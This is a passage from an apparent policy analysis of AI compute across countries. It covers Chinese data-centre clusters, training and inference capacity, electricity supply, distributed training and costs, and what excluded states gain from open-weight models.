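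Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so 160,000 would come to about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has now. They would also take up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China can build bigger clusters by concentrating its chips, but this would leave fewer for other Chinese companies.

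### What Chinese clusters have trained

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence that developers can train a large model from scratch on Chinese chips. It uses only about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. From these figures, Cunningham estimates the compute as

$$6 \times 48\times10^{9} \times 35\times10^{12} \approx 1.0\times10^{25}\text{ operations}$$

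This is three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 needed, and would take about 33 days on 50,000 chips of the kind Meituan probably used. But it is only about a fiftieth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025.

The number of chips is about right for that much training, which makes Meituan's claim more credible, but outside tests of the model can't show what hardware Meituan used.

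There is less evidence for DeepSeek V4. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training, but Huawei's announcement didn't specify which stage. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the post-training. The chip count is not evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for the first and most demanding stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens.

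Cunningham also estimates how many Huawei chips it would take to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. If Moonshot used about as many tokens as Meituan, the final training run needed $2.4\times10^{25}$ operations. About 27,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs could do this in 90 days, or 81,000 in 30 days. In theory, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could do it in five days. The final run may be a fifth or less of the total computation, because developers also have to test designs and data and do post-training. Cunningham concludes that the whole project would take 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year.

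DeepSeek's planned cluster is larger than that. If DeepSeek gets the chips and can keep them running, a Chinese company could train a model of Kimi K3's class almost entirely on domestic hardware in 2027 or 2028. China had already reached that level with foreign chips by July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. They also can't easily combine different makes of Chinese chip in one training run. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, but these use different software, links and number formats from Huawei's. A developer can use the Cambricon chips for experiments or inference and keep the Huawei chips together for the main training run.

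### Who has the electricity

Electricity is tied to a place, as chip factories are, but the United States doesn't dominate its supply. China has far more electricity available for AI than it has chips to use it, while American builders often have chips on order but no site with enough power to run them.

OpenAI's computing used about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November, and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW, although Colossus 2 has more computing power. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2024, or 47 GW on average. The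 United States accounted for about 45% of that and China for 25%.

In the United States, a request to connect 200 MW or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Utilities are also reluctant to build power lines for a customer that might go bankrupt. But the grid has spare capacity outside peak hours. One study found room for 76 GW of new data centres if they agreed to reduce their power use for about 22 hours a year.

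Many companies avoid the wait by generating their own power. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Civil rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI was running the turbines without permits. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 turbines in satellite images from May. xAI responded that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

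China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50 GW, according to the two countries' energy agencies. Solar panels and wind turbines produce much less than their rated output on average, but even a sixth of 430 GW is over 70 GW, more than all the world's data centres used that year. China also has long-distance lines that can carry over 10 GW, whereas the largest American corridors carry 6 to 7 GW.

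Companies are moving to Inner Mongolia for its cheap land, cheap electricity and cool climate, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports. Envision, a Chinese energy company, opened a campus there in August with a planned capacity of 2 GW, about twice what New Carlisle can use today. The amount of computing it does will depend on how many chips Envision and its customers can get.

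### Why cheap power only partly makes up for weaker chips

A data centre's computing speed divided by its power is the number of operations it performs per joule of energy (one watt for one second). The results below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for the two sites.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | $1.6\times10^{20}$ | $2.2\times10^{21}$ |
| Power for computers | 170 MW | 946 MW |
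| Operations per joule | 0.94 trillion | 2.3 trillion |

Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing as Horinger from the same electricity. To match it with the 910C chips used at Horinger, Huawei would need about 1.5 million chips and 2.3 GW. China could supply the electricity, but 1.5 million chips is Huawei's entire expected output for 2026, and most of those chips are less powerful than the 910C.

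The disadvantage is larger in training, because slow links and failures waste more of a Chinese cluster's time. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 trains eight to ten times as fast as an Ascend 910C. A chip at Colossus 2 uses about 1.4 times as much power as one at Horinger, so the Huawei chips would need roughly six to seven times as much electricity for the same training run.

Huawei's newer chips may now be almost as energy-efficient as Nvidia's for inference. Cunningham estimates that the Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300, and the older 910C about three times as much. Yet Epoch AI projects that the 950DT building at Horinger will add only 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, fewer operations per joule than the older buildings. The two estimates are compatible because H100e measures arithmetic performance, while inference speed often depends on memory.

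Cheap electricity doesn't save much money either. At an illustrative price of $80 per megawatt-hour, a constant 946 MW costs about $660 million a year. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion to build, or about $7.2 billion a year if its owner writes it off over five years. Electricity is then about 8% of the combined annual cost, so even free power would offset only a small increase in the cost of chips.

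Plentiful power helps China more by letting it use new chips quickly. Huawei's entire expected output for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would need 1.9 GW at Horinger's efficiency. Nvidia's expected output, equivalent to 23 million H100s, would need almost 20 GW even at Colossus 2's better efficiency. An extra gigawatt is therefore worth much more to American companies than to Chinese ones, which would have few chips to run with it.

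So far, American builders have found enough power to stay ahead. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in under 16 months, while Horinger took 34 months to reach 170 MW. If power becomes scarce enough to leave American chips in storage, China's disadvantage will shrink, but the shortage won't give Chinese companies any more compute.

### The Gulf and the Iran war

Several Gulf states also have plenty of energy, and the money to build data centres. In May 2025 Epoch AI listed plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, 1.5 GW at Neom in Saudi Arabia and 500 MW for the Saudi company Humain, all to be completed around 2030. American export licences for chips limit these states more than electricity does. In November 2025 the US government approved chips equivalent to roughly 175,000 H100s for G42 and Humain, which would use only about 150 MW at Colossus 2's efficiency.

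The 2026 Iran war made these projects riskier. Heavy equipment shipped to Abu Dhabi, such as transformers, normally has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Neom is on the Red Sea and less exposed to a blockade of the strait, but a data centre anywhere in the region could be in range of missiles.

At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, the full Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $190 billion, and its owners couldn't move the buildings if fighting resumed. Most of the planned capacity isn't due until the end of the decade, so delays caused by the war would barely show in today's figures. The risk of renewed fighting may lead investors to build in stages or choose another region, even if Gulf power remains cheaper.

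### Linking distant data centres

A company that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run across several sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the approach by training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have trained several frontier models this way.

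Epoch AI calculated whether a 10 GW training run could be spread across 23 American sites, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The hypothetical run trains a model with 72 trillion weights over 100 days. It needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. The sites have to exchange their gradients in under a quarter of a second per update if this is to take up no more than 5% of the time.

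Light needs about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre, so the 4,800 km route adds 24 milliseconds. The rest of the time goes to sending the data. With 16 bits per weight and a link that carries 6 petabits a second, the exchange takes

$$4{,}800 \times 5\times10^{-6} + \frac{72\times10^{12} \times 16}{6\times10^{15}} \approx 0.22\text{ seconds}$$

A link this fast has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. It expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because splitting a training run between sites makes it harder to manage and requires permits in many places.

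China could link its data centres in the same way, but it would gain less. If Horinger and the two other Chinese sites of similar size were linked, they would have around 250,000 H100e in total, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 has at one site. Linking sites by fibre helps when no single site has enough power, but China is mainly short of chips.

### Training over the internet

Small groups without a large data centre have tried to train models over ordinary internet connections. Most use a version of DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine their total changes instead of exchanging a gradient at every step. With 500 steps between exchanges, this cuts communication 500-fold.

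The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the combined model worse. In the *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* experiment, exchanging every 500 steps instead of every 100 kept the chips busy 74% of the time, up from 36%. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 22.7. Adding sites also makes the method less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result.

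The largest run of this kind by March 2026 was the one that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers whose owners could join or leave at any time. The participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps. They sent just the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, each exchange was smaller by a factor of

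$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (2+12)} \approx 146$$

Together with the 30-step interval, this reduced communication about 4,400-fold. A participant uploaded around 2 gigabytes per exchange instead of nearly 300.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did a little worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule because fewer participants took part than planned.

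The run took about $4.8\times10^{23}$ operations, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and about a thousandth of Grok 4's. Training over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that it would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that they will. The technology could probably support much larger runs, but the number of chips people are willing to contribute limits their size. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about $2\times10^{25}$ operations in 100 days at its peak, twice as many as LongCat-2.0 needed.

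An excluded state would have trouble organising even a run like Covenant-72B. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which the United States doesn't allow companies to sell to China, and the participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. A government could set up its own storage and require local companies to take part, but those companies would be contributing chips the country already had.

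Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than the earlier stages of training. Much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which each computer can do alone with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. The American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way on more than 800 machines. The machines that generated attempts did about four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. Even batches of 200 or 300 smuggled chips are useful for this work, so a state with one large cluster could save it for the steps that need fast links.

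## Inference compute: how many copies a country can run

A country needs to download a model's weights only once, but it needs more chips as more people and agents use the model at once. An office can run Amazon's open-weight model Ergo on a server or two, but a whole economy would need data centres full of servers.

### What one copy needs

A chip can only use weights stored in its own memory or in the memory of a closely linked chip. A model needs memory equal to its number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to TrustList's *Ergo* (2026), and Raschka lists the same figures. Amazon published the model at three levels of precision.

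| Precision | Bytes per weight | Weights × bytes | Actual file | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 550 GB | 626 GB | 8 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 1.10 TB | 1.17 TB | 15 |
| 16-bit | 2 | 2.20 TB | 2.22 TB | 28 |

The two smaller files exceed the simple product partly because these formats store scaling factors alongside the weights. Lower precision saves memory but can make a model slightly worse.

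Eight H100s make up one standard server with 640 GB of memory, so the 4-bit version of Ergo just fits and leaves 14 GB free. The server needs that space for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in a user's conversation. Without it, the chips would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the cache for Kimi K2.6, an open model of about Ergo's size. A request of 8,000 tokens takes 280 MB, or 35 KB per token. The cache for an agent with 128,000 tokens of code and notes would take about 4.5 GB. If Ergo's cache is similar, one server has room for the model and three such agents.

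Each token takes about two operations per active weight, one multiplication and one addition:

$$2 \times 55\times10^{9} = 1.1\times10^{11}\text{ operations}$$

An H100 can do about $1.98\times10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second, enough for 18,000 tokens. A single user gets far fewer, because the chips must also read the active weights from memory for every token, which is about 31 GB for Ergo at 4-bit precision. Eight H100s can together read 26.8 terabytes a second, which limits them to about 860 tokens a second for one user. They can do enough operations for 144,000, so the processors would be idle more than 99% of the time.

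Operators avoid this waste by batching, which means generating tokens for many users each time the chips read the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens use different experts, so a large batch requires reading nearly all of the weights at each step. Split among hundreds of users, that is still little data per user. But each user's KV cache serves only that user, and the chips have to read it again for every token. Memory bandwidth therefore often determines how fast a model can generate text, especially when conversations are long.

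Reading a prompt is limited by arithmetic instead, because the model can process all its tokens together. While the model writes answers for one batch, operators can use the processors' idle time to read the prompts of the next. They can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this increases total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

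### Upper bounds for two fleets

How many people or agents Ergo could serve depends on the fleet. Consider one of 10,000 H100e and another of 1 million. The small fleet is about the size of DeepSeek's reported stock of Huawei chips, and the large one is slightly below the 1.2 million H100e that Chinese companies had acquired by the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

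- Every H100e is an actual H100 with 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, and every chip does nothing but inference.
- Each group of 16 chips holds one 4-bit copy of Ergo, which leaves 654 GB for KV caches.
- Ergo's KV cache takes 35 kilobytes per token, like that of Kimi K2.6.
- Each user or agent receives 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's calculation.
- A chat request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.
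- An agent has 128,000 tokens of context, which stay in memory, so the chips never process them twice.
- The chips always run at peak speed and lose no time to failures or communication. The calculation also ignores attention, the arithmetic that relates each token to earlier ones.

For chat, arithmetic is the limit. The chips process eight input tokens for every token they write, so each chip can produce

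$$\frac{1.98\times10^{15}}{9 \times 1.1\times10^{11}} \approx 2{,}000\text{ output tokens a second}$$

which is enough for 57 users. For agents, the limit is memory. At 4.5 GB each, 146 agents fit in a group of 16 chips, or about nine per chip. An H100 can read its full memory about 42 times a second, so it can just supply each agent with 35 tokens.

| Upper bound | 10,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
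|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | 625 | 62,500 |
| Chat users at the same moment | 570,000 | 57 million |
| Agents at the same moment | 91,000 | 9.1 million |

Chat users can easily share chips because they spend most of the day doing something else. If each person asked for ten 1,000-token answers a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, the small fleet could serve at most about 170 million people. Even a tenth of that capacity could provide a chatbot for a medium-sized country. An agent working around the clock occupies its share of memory all the time, but it runs 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee works. The small fleet's 91,000 agents would therefore work as many hours as about 380,000 people.

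Real fleets fall short of the upper bound. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark measures agents directly and, according to Nvidia, replays recorded programming sessions. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 1.4 agents per H200. At that rate, the small fleet could run 14,000 agents and the large one 1.4 million, less than a sixth of the upper bound. The comparison is rough because the test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has almost 50% more weights than Ergo.

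Newer chips do far better than their H100e rating suggests. In the same benchmark, a GB300, which counts as about 2.5 H100e, ran 57.5 agents. That is 23 agents per H100e, about 16 times as many as on the H200 and more than the upper bound for the H100. A GB300 has 288 GB of memory, can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers and shares fast links with 71 other chips. Nvidia reports that the GB300's advantage over the H200 grows with model size, from up to 15 times the output per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro to up to 80 times for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

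Nvidia has an interest in making its old chips look obsolete, and "up to" figures describe the most favourable cases. But even a much smaller difference would matter for excluded states, which mostly have older Nvidia chips and Huawei chips. Two countries with the same H100e total may be able to run very different numbers of agents.

### The argument that total compute matters more than the best model

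In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that Americans should focus instead on the total stock of chips, where the United States had a lasting advantage. He put the American share of the world's AI compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%.

Heim compares AI chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't make many units or try out many new products, and it has to spread its fixed costs over fewer sales. He also compares running copies of a model to employing workers. If each copy is a "virtual employee", a country's compute determines how many it can put to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. Higher productivity in these fields would then give the country more money for chips.

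Heim says the United States could employ roughly ten times as many AI agents as China. His own figures for each country's share of compute give a ratio of 6.4. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report more recent shares in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, which give a ratio of about seven. The actual ratio for agents could be higher, because American companies have more of the newest chips.

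Export controls do little to stop a single training run because a government or company can concentrate its chips on that run. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and the United States 75%. If China put two-thirds of its share into one national project, that project would have 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company might have 15 to 20%, since American chips are split among many competitors. China would then have at least half as much compute for its best model as the leading American company, despite having a fifth as much overall as the United States.

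Concentrating chips doesn't help with mass use, since a chip assigned to the national project can't answer a customer's question at the same time. A training run also ends after a few months, while users keep coming back. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If Ergo processed that many tokens without reusing any cached input, it would need

$$60\times10^{12} \times 1.1\times10^{11} \approx 6.6\times10^{24}\text{ operations}$$

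This is twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and two-thirds of that used to train LongCat-2.0. Meta's employees probably sent much of the same text repeatedly, so caching would reduce the figure considerably. Even so, one company's staff can use as much compute in a few months as a large training run, and a country has many such companies.

OpenAI has also needed chips for more than training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure is more than all the compute Chinese companies had acquired by then, again excluding smuggled chips. GPT-6 Astra's training cluster of about 250,000 H100e equals 15% of OpenAI's 2025 total, and OpenAI has added more chips since.

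Heim was too optimistic about Chinese models, which have trailed American ones by seven months on average. The United States is ahead both in its best model and in how many copies it can run. His argument also holds only if there is enough useful work for all the extra copies. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of high-bandwidth memory production to estimate how many agents the world could run on chips made from 2025 to 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the estimate at 33 to 171 million agents if they use frontier models. Li and Bye warn that demand may not grow fast enough to use them all. If it doesn't, some American chips will bring in little revenue, and China's smaller stock will matter less.

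In the same estimate, running DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of a frontier model would let the hardware support about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with the frontier model. An excluded state with a small fleet can therefore run a large number of agents if it accepts a weaker model, but other states can do the same.

### Fewer chips can also mean worse answers

Models usually do better on hard problems when they can use more compute at inference, whether to reason longer before answering, make several attempts, or check their work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* finds that for tasks a model can solve at all, adding inference compute is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. It also reports an argument that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If so, limiting output length hurts the newest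 models more than it hurt older ones.

Results published by Amazon (2026) show how much extra inference a weaker model might need. On a set of very long software tasks that it kept out of training, Ergo succeeded 20.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 72.6% of the time. Suppose that each attempt has the same independent chance of success and that the user can always recognise a correct result. Ergo's chance of at least one success in six attempts is then

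$$1-(1-0.205)^6 \approx 75\%$$

so a user with six times as much inference compute could match one attempt by Fable. In reality, attempts aren't independent. A model that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again, and somebody or something has to pick out the correct result.

A state with plenty of chips can therefore make up for part of a model's weakness, while one with few chips may not even get the model's normal performance. Benchmark scores usually come from tests that give the model ample time to reason. An operator who has to serve ten times as many users as planned can cut the reasoning short, but the model will then perform below its benchmark scores. The months-long lag of open-weight models applies to well-equipped users, and the effective lag is longer for poorly equipped ones.

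An operator can also serve more users by reducing speed instead of quality. Larger batches let each chip serve more users until its arithmetic speed becomes the limit, but each user waits longer for every token. Epoch AI puts this limit at about 870 simultaneous users for a rack of 72 GB200 chips when each request has 8,000 input tokens, and at 130 when each has 25,000. Long documents and agent tasks therefore use up a fleet's spare capacity quickly.

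### Signs of shortage

Even companies that can buy any chip are short of inference compute. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% during 2026. It estimates that token use is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year. The estimate for token use is uncertain because it mixes tokens from small and large models.

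The shortage looks much worse in China, where H200 prices have tripled in a year and Huawei can't meet demand. Training and inference there also compete for the same scarce chips.

A company without enough chips has to ration its service by raising prices, limiting how much each customer uses, or moving customers to a smaller model. Epoch AI expects a worldwide shortage to raise the price of frontier models while ordinary users switch to cheaper ones. A Chinese company with the same number of customers as an American one would have to ration sooner.

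Revenue is consistent with this. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But low prices in China and weaker models would also reduce revenue, so we can't tell from revenue how many customers the companies turned away.

### What falling costs do for a small fleet

Running a model of any given ability is getting cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost falls 13-fold a year on average, with declines of 7- to 10-fold on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6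 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

A 13-fold yearly fall compounds to 169-fold over two years. If the whole fall came from models that need less compute, a fleet that can run 91,000 agents today could, with no new chips, run 15 million of the same ability in two years.

That is too generous, because buyers' prices fall for several reasons. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline to competition between sellers and better hardware as well as better algorithms. A state that owns a fixed set of chips gains nothing when Amazon accepts a smaller profit or Nvidia sells a better chip. Roodman and Bye say the cost of AI is falling six times as fast as the cost of computing power, which implies computing power gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Removing the effect of cheaper computing power leaves at most an 8.5-fold yearly improvement for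 a fixed fleet, and some of that must still come from lower profit margins.

The cost of a given level of ability also falls more slowly over time. It falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches that level, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Open-weight models arrive some months into this decline, so a state that relies on them should expect slower cost declines from then on than the early rate suggests.

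*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the wider market, including buyers who pay for expensive models. Zhu's result also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the index by 0.49 log points a year.

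The table applies these rates to the upper bounds for Ergo, as if every price cut let the same chips run more agents.

| Yearly fall in cost | Gain in two years | Agents on 10,000 H100e | Agents on 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Zhu, per task) | 1× | 91,000 | 9.1 million |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 4.3× | 390,000 | 39 million |
| 8.5-fold (Roodman and Bye, without cheaper hardware) | 72× | 6.6 million | 660 million |
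| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 169× | 15 million | 1.5 billion |

The large fleet gains by the same factor in every case because its owner can run the same efficient models, so it always has 100 times as many agents. The small fleet can do what the large fleet does today after 1.8 years if costs fall 13-fold a year, and after 6.3 years if they fall 2.1-fold a year. This is the access effect applied to running models. But the owner of the large fleet can use the same savings to run more agents, better models or longer reasoning.

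In practice, the large fleet also grows. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the large fleet tripled every year and the small one stayed the same, the ratio between them would rise from 100 to 900 in two years. Owners of growing fleets also get the newest chips, which outperform older chips by a wider margin at running agents than at arithmetic.

Older chips may not get the full benefit of better software, because new methods often rely on features they lack, such as 4-bit arithmetic. The best open models are also getting larger. The weights of Kimi K3 take about 1.4 terabytes at 4-bit precision, so it takes 18 H100s just to hold them, before serving any users. A state that always switches to the best open model may be able to run fewer copies each time, even though matching last year's model now takes less compute. It has to choose between keeping up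 with the frontier and serving more people.

### Buying tokens from a foreign host

A country without enough chips can pay a foreign company to run an open-weight model. Amazon's cloud service for AI models, Bedrock, charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. A chat request with 8,000 tokens of input and a 1,000-token answer therefore costs 1.1 cents. If ten million people each made ten such requests a day, the bill would be about $400 million a year. Serving those requests domestically would take about 580 H100s if each chip reached its upper bound on throughput, and perhaps several times as many in practice.

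Agents cost much more. On Amazon's software tasks, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task. An agent working continuously at that rate costs about $5.90 an hour, or $52,000 a year, so 10,000 would cost about $520 million a year. A government can start or stop buying this compute at any time, whereas a data centre takes years to pay for itself.

The seller can also close an account at any time on its government's orders, or give other customers priority when chips are scarce. The American rule of November 2026 already limits how much computing power data centres may supply to Chinese companies, and Washington could restrict the sale of tokens to other countries too. The seller also handles the buyer's questions and documents. TrustList notes that Bedrock offers to retain no data, but a foreign ministry would have to trust Amazon and the US government to respect that promise.

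This dependence is less severe with open weights than with a closed model. A customer that loses access to Ergo on Bedrock can run the same model on its own chips or at another host, and it can keep any version it has adapted to its own data. If it had relied on Claude instead, it would have to change models and might have to rewrite and retest its software.

Switching hosts can still make a model slower or harder to run. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, so it is unclear how easily others will be able to run it at first. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo writes more than 400 tokens a second on standard Bedrock and 2,200 in a preview that uses Amazon's newest inference chips. The faster version may not be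 available anywhere else, so a business that depends on it could lose that speed by moving the weights to another host.

A state under embargo has even fewer alternatives. If American companies stop serving it, the obvious replacements are Chinese hosts, which are also short of chips. Other countries cut off at the same time would compete for the same capacity. A government can limit the damage by buying most of its tokens abroad and keeping enough chips at home for essential services. With 10,000 H100s, it could keep a national chatbot running through a cutoff, but most of the agents it had been renting would stop.

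## Economic parity: what an excluded state gains from open weights

A country that has downloaded a good model and found chips to run it still has to turn them into economic output. Countries adopted earlier technologies at different times and then used them to very different degrees. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures both differences for 25 technologies, from spinning spindles (1779) to the internet (1983), in 139 countries.

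### Earlier arrival, thinner use

The two economists used a historical database that counts either what a technology produced, such as tons of steel from electric furnaces, or how many machines a country had, such as computers. Use of a technology, relative to national income, usually follows a curve that is steep at first and then flattens. In simplified form,

$$\ln\frac{\text{use}}{\text{income}} = i + bt + c\,\ln(t-\tau-D)$$

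where $t$ is the current year and $\tau$ the year of invention. The adoption lag $D$ is the number of years before a country starts using the technology, and $i$ is how intensively it uses the technology in the long run. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, while thinner use moves it down. Because the curve flattens with the years since adoption, Comin and Mestieri could infer from its shape when a country had started and from its height how intensively the country used the technology.

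The average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used a technology on average 47% as intensively as Western ones. Both gaps changed over time. The table shows estimates of each gap from Comin and Mestieri's trend lines for technologies invented in 1820 and 1983.

| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Lag in other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
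| Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones | 55% | 24% |

The delay between new technologies reaching Western countries and reaching the rest of the world shrank from 42 years to about three, but the gap in how much countries used them outweighed this progress. Western incomes were 1.9 times as high as incomes elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times as high in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread of technology account for three-quarters of this divergence. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and limited use in the twentieth. People outside the West still became much richer, but their countries moved further from parity.

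The trend towards less intensive use of newer technologies is rough, because the date of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West. In the average country with data, use was lowest for harvesters and cars, at 24% and 27% of the Western level, while internet use was at 47%. A digital technology may therefore be used more intensively than the trend line suggests. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged, so we can't infer from their result whether the same causes apply to AI.

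AI repeats the first half of the pattern in an extreme form. Anyone can download new weights on the day of publication, and even Chinese developers' own models trail American ones by only months. For the second half, nobody has comparable data on use, but compute per person is a rough substitute. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and 340 million people, and China has about 10% and 1.4 billion. That gives the average American

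$$\frac{72/340}{10/1{,}400} \approx 30$$

times as much. The ratio exaggerates the difference in use, because American data centres also serve foreign customers and do much of the world's training. Even if the true ratio were ten, the gap would still be wider than Comin and Mestieri found for almost any technology. The causes also differ. A poor country may use few tractors because farmers can't afford them, whereas Alibaba has the money for chips that it can't legally buy.

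### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain economic leadership more by spreading a new technology through the economy than by inventing it first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) deals with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that have uses in almost every industry. In an older theory, a country rises by dominating new industries and collecting the profits. Ding thinks these profits are small compared with what an economy gains when thousands of ordinary companies adopt the technology, a process that can take decades.

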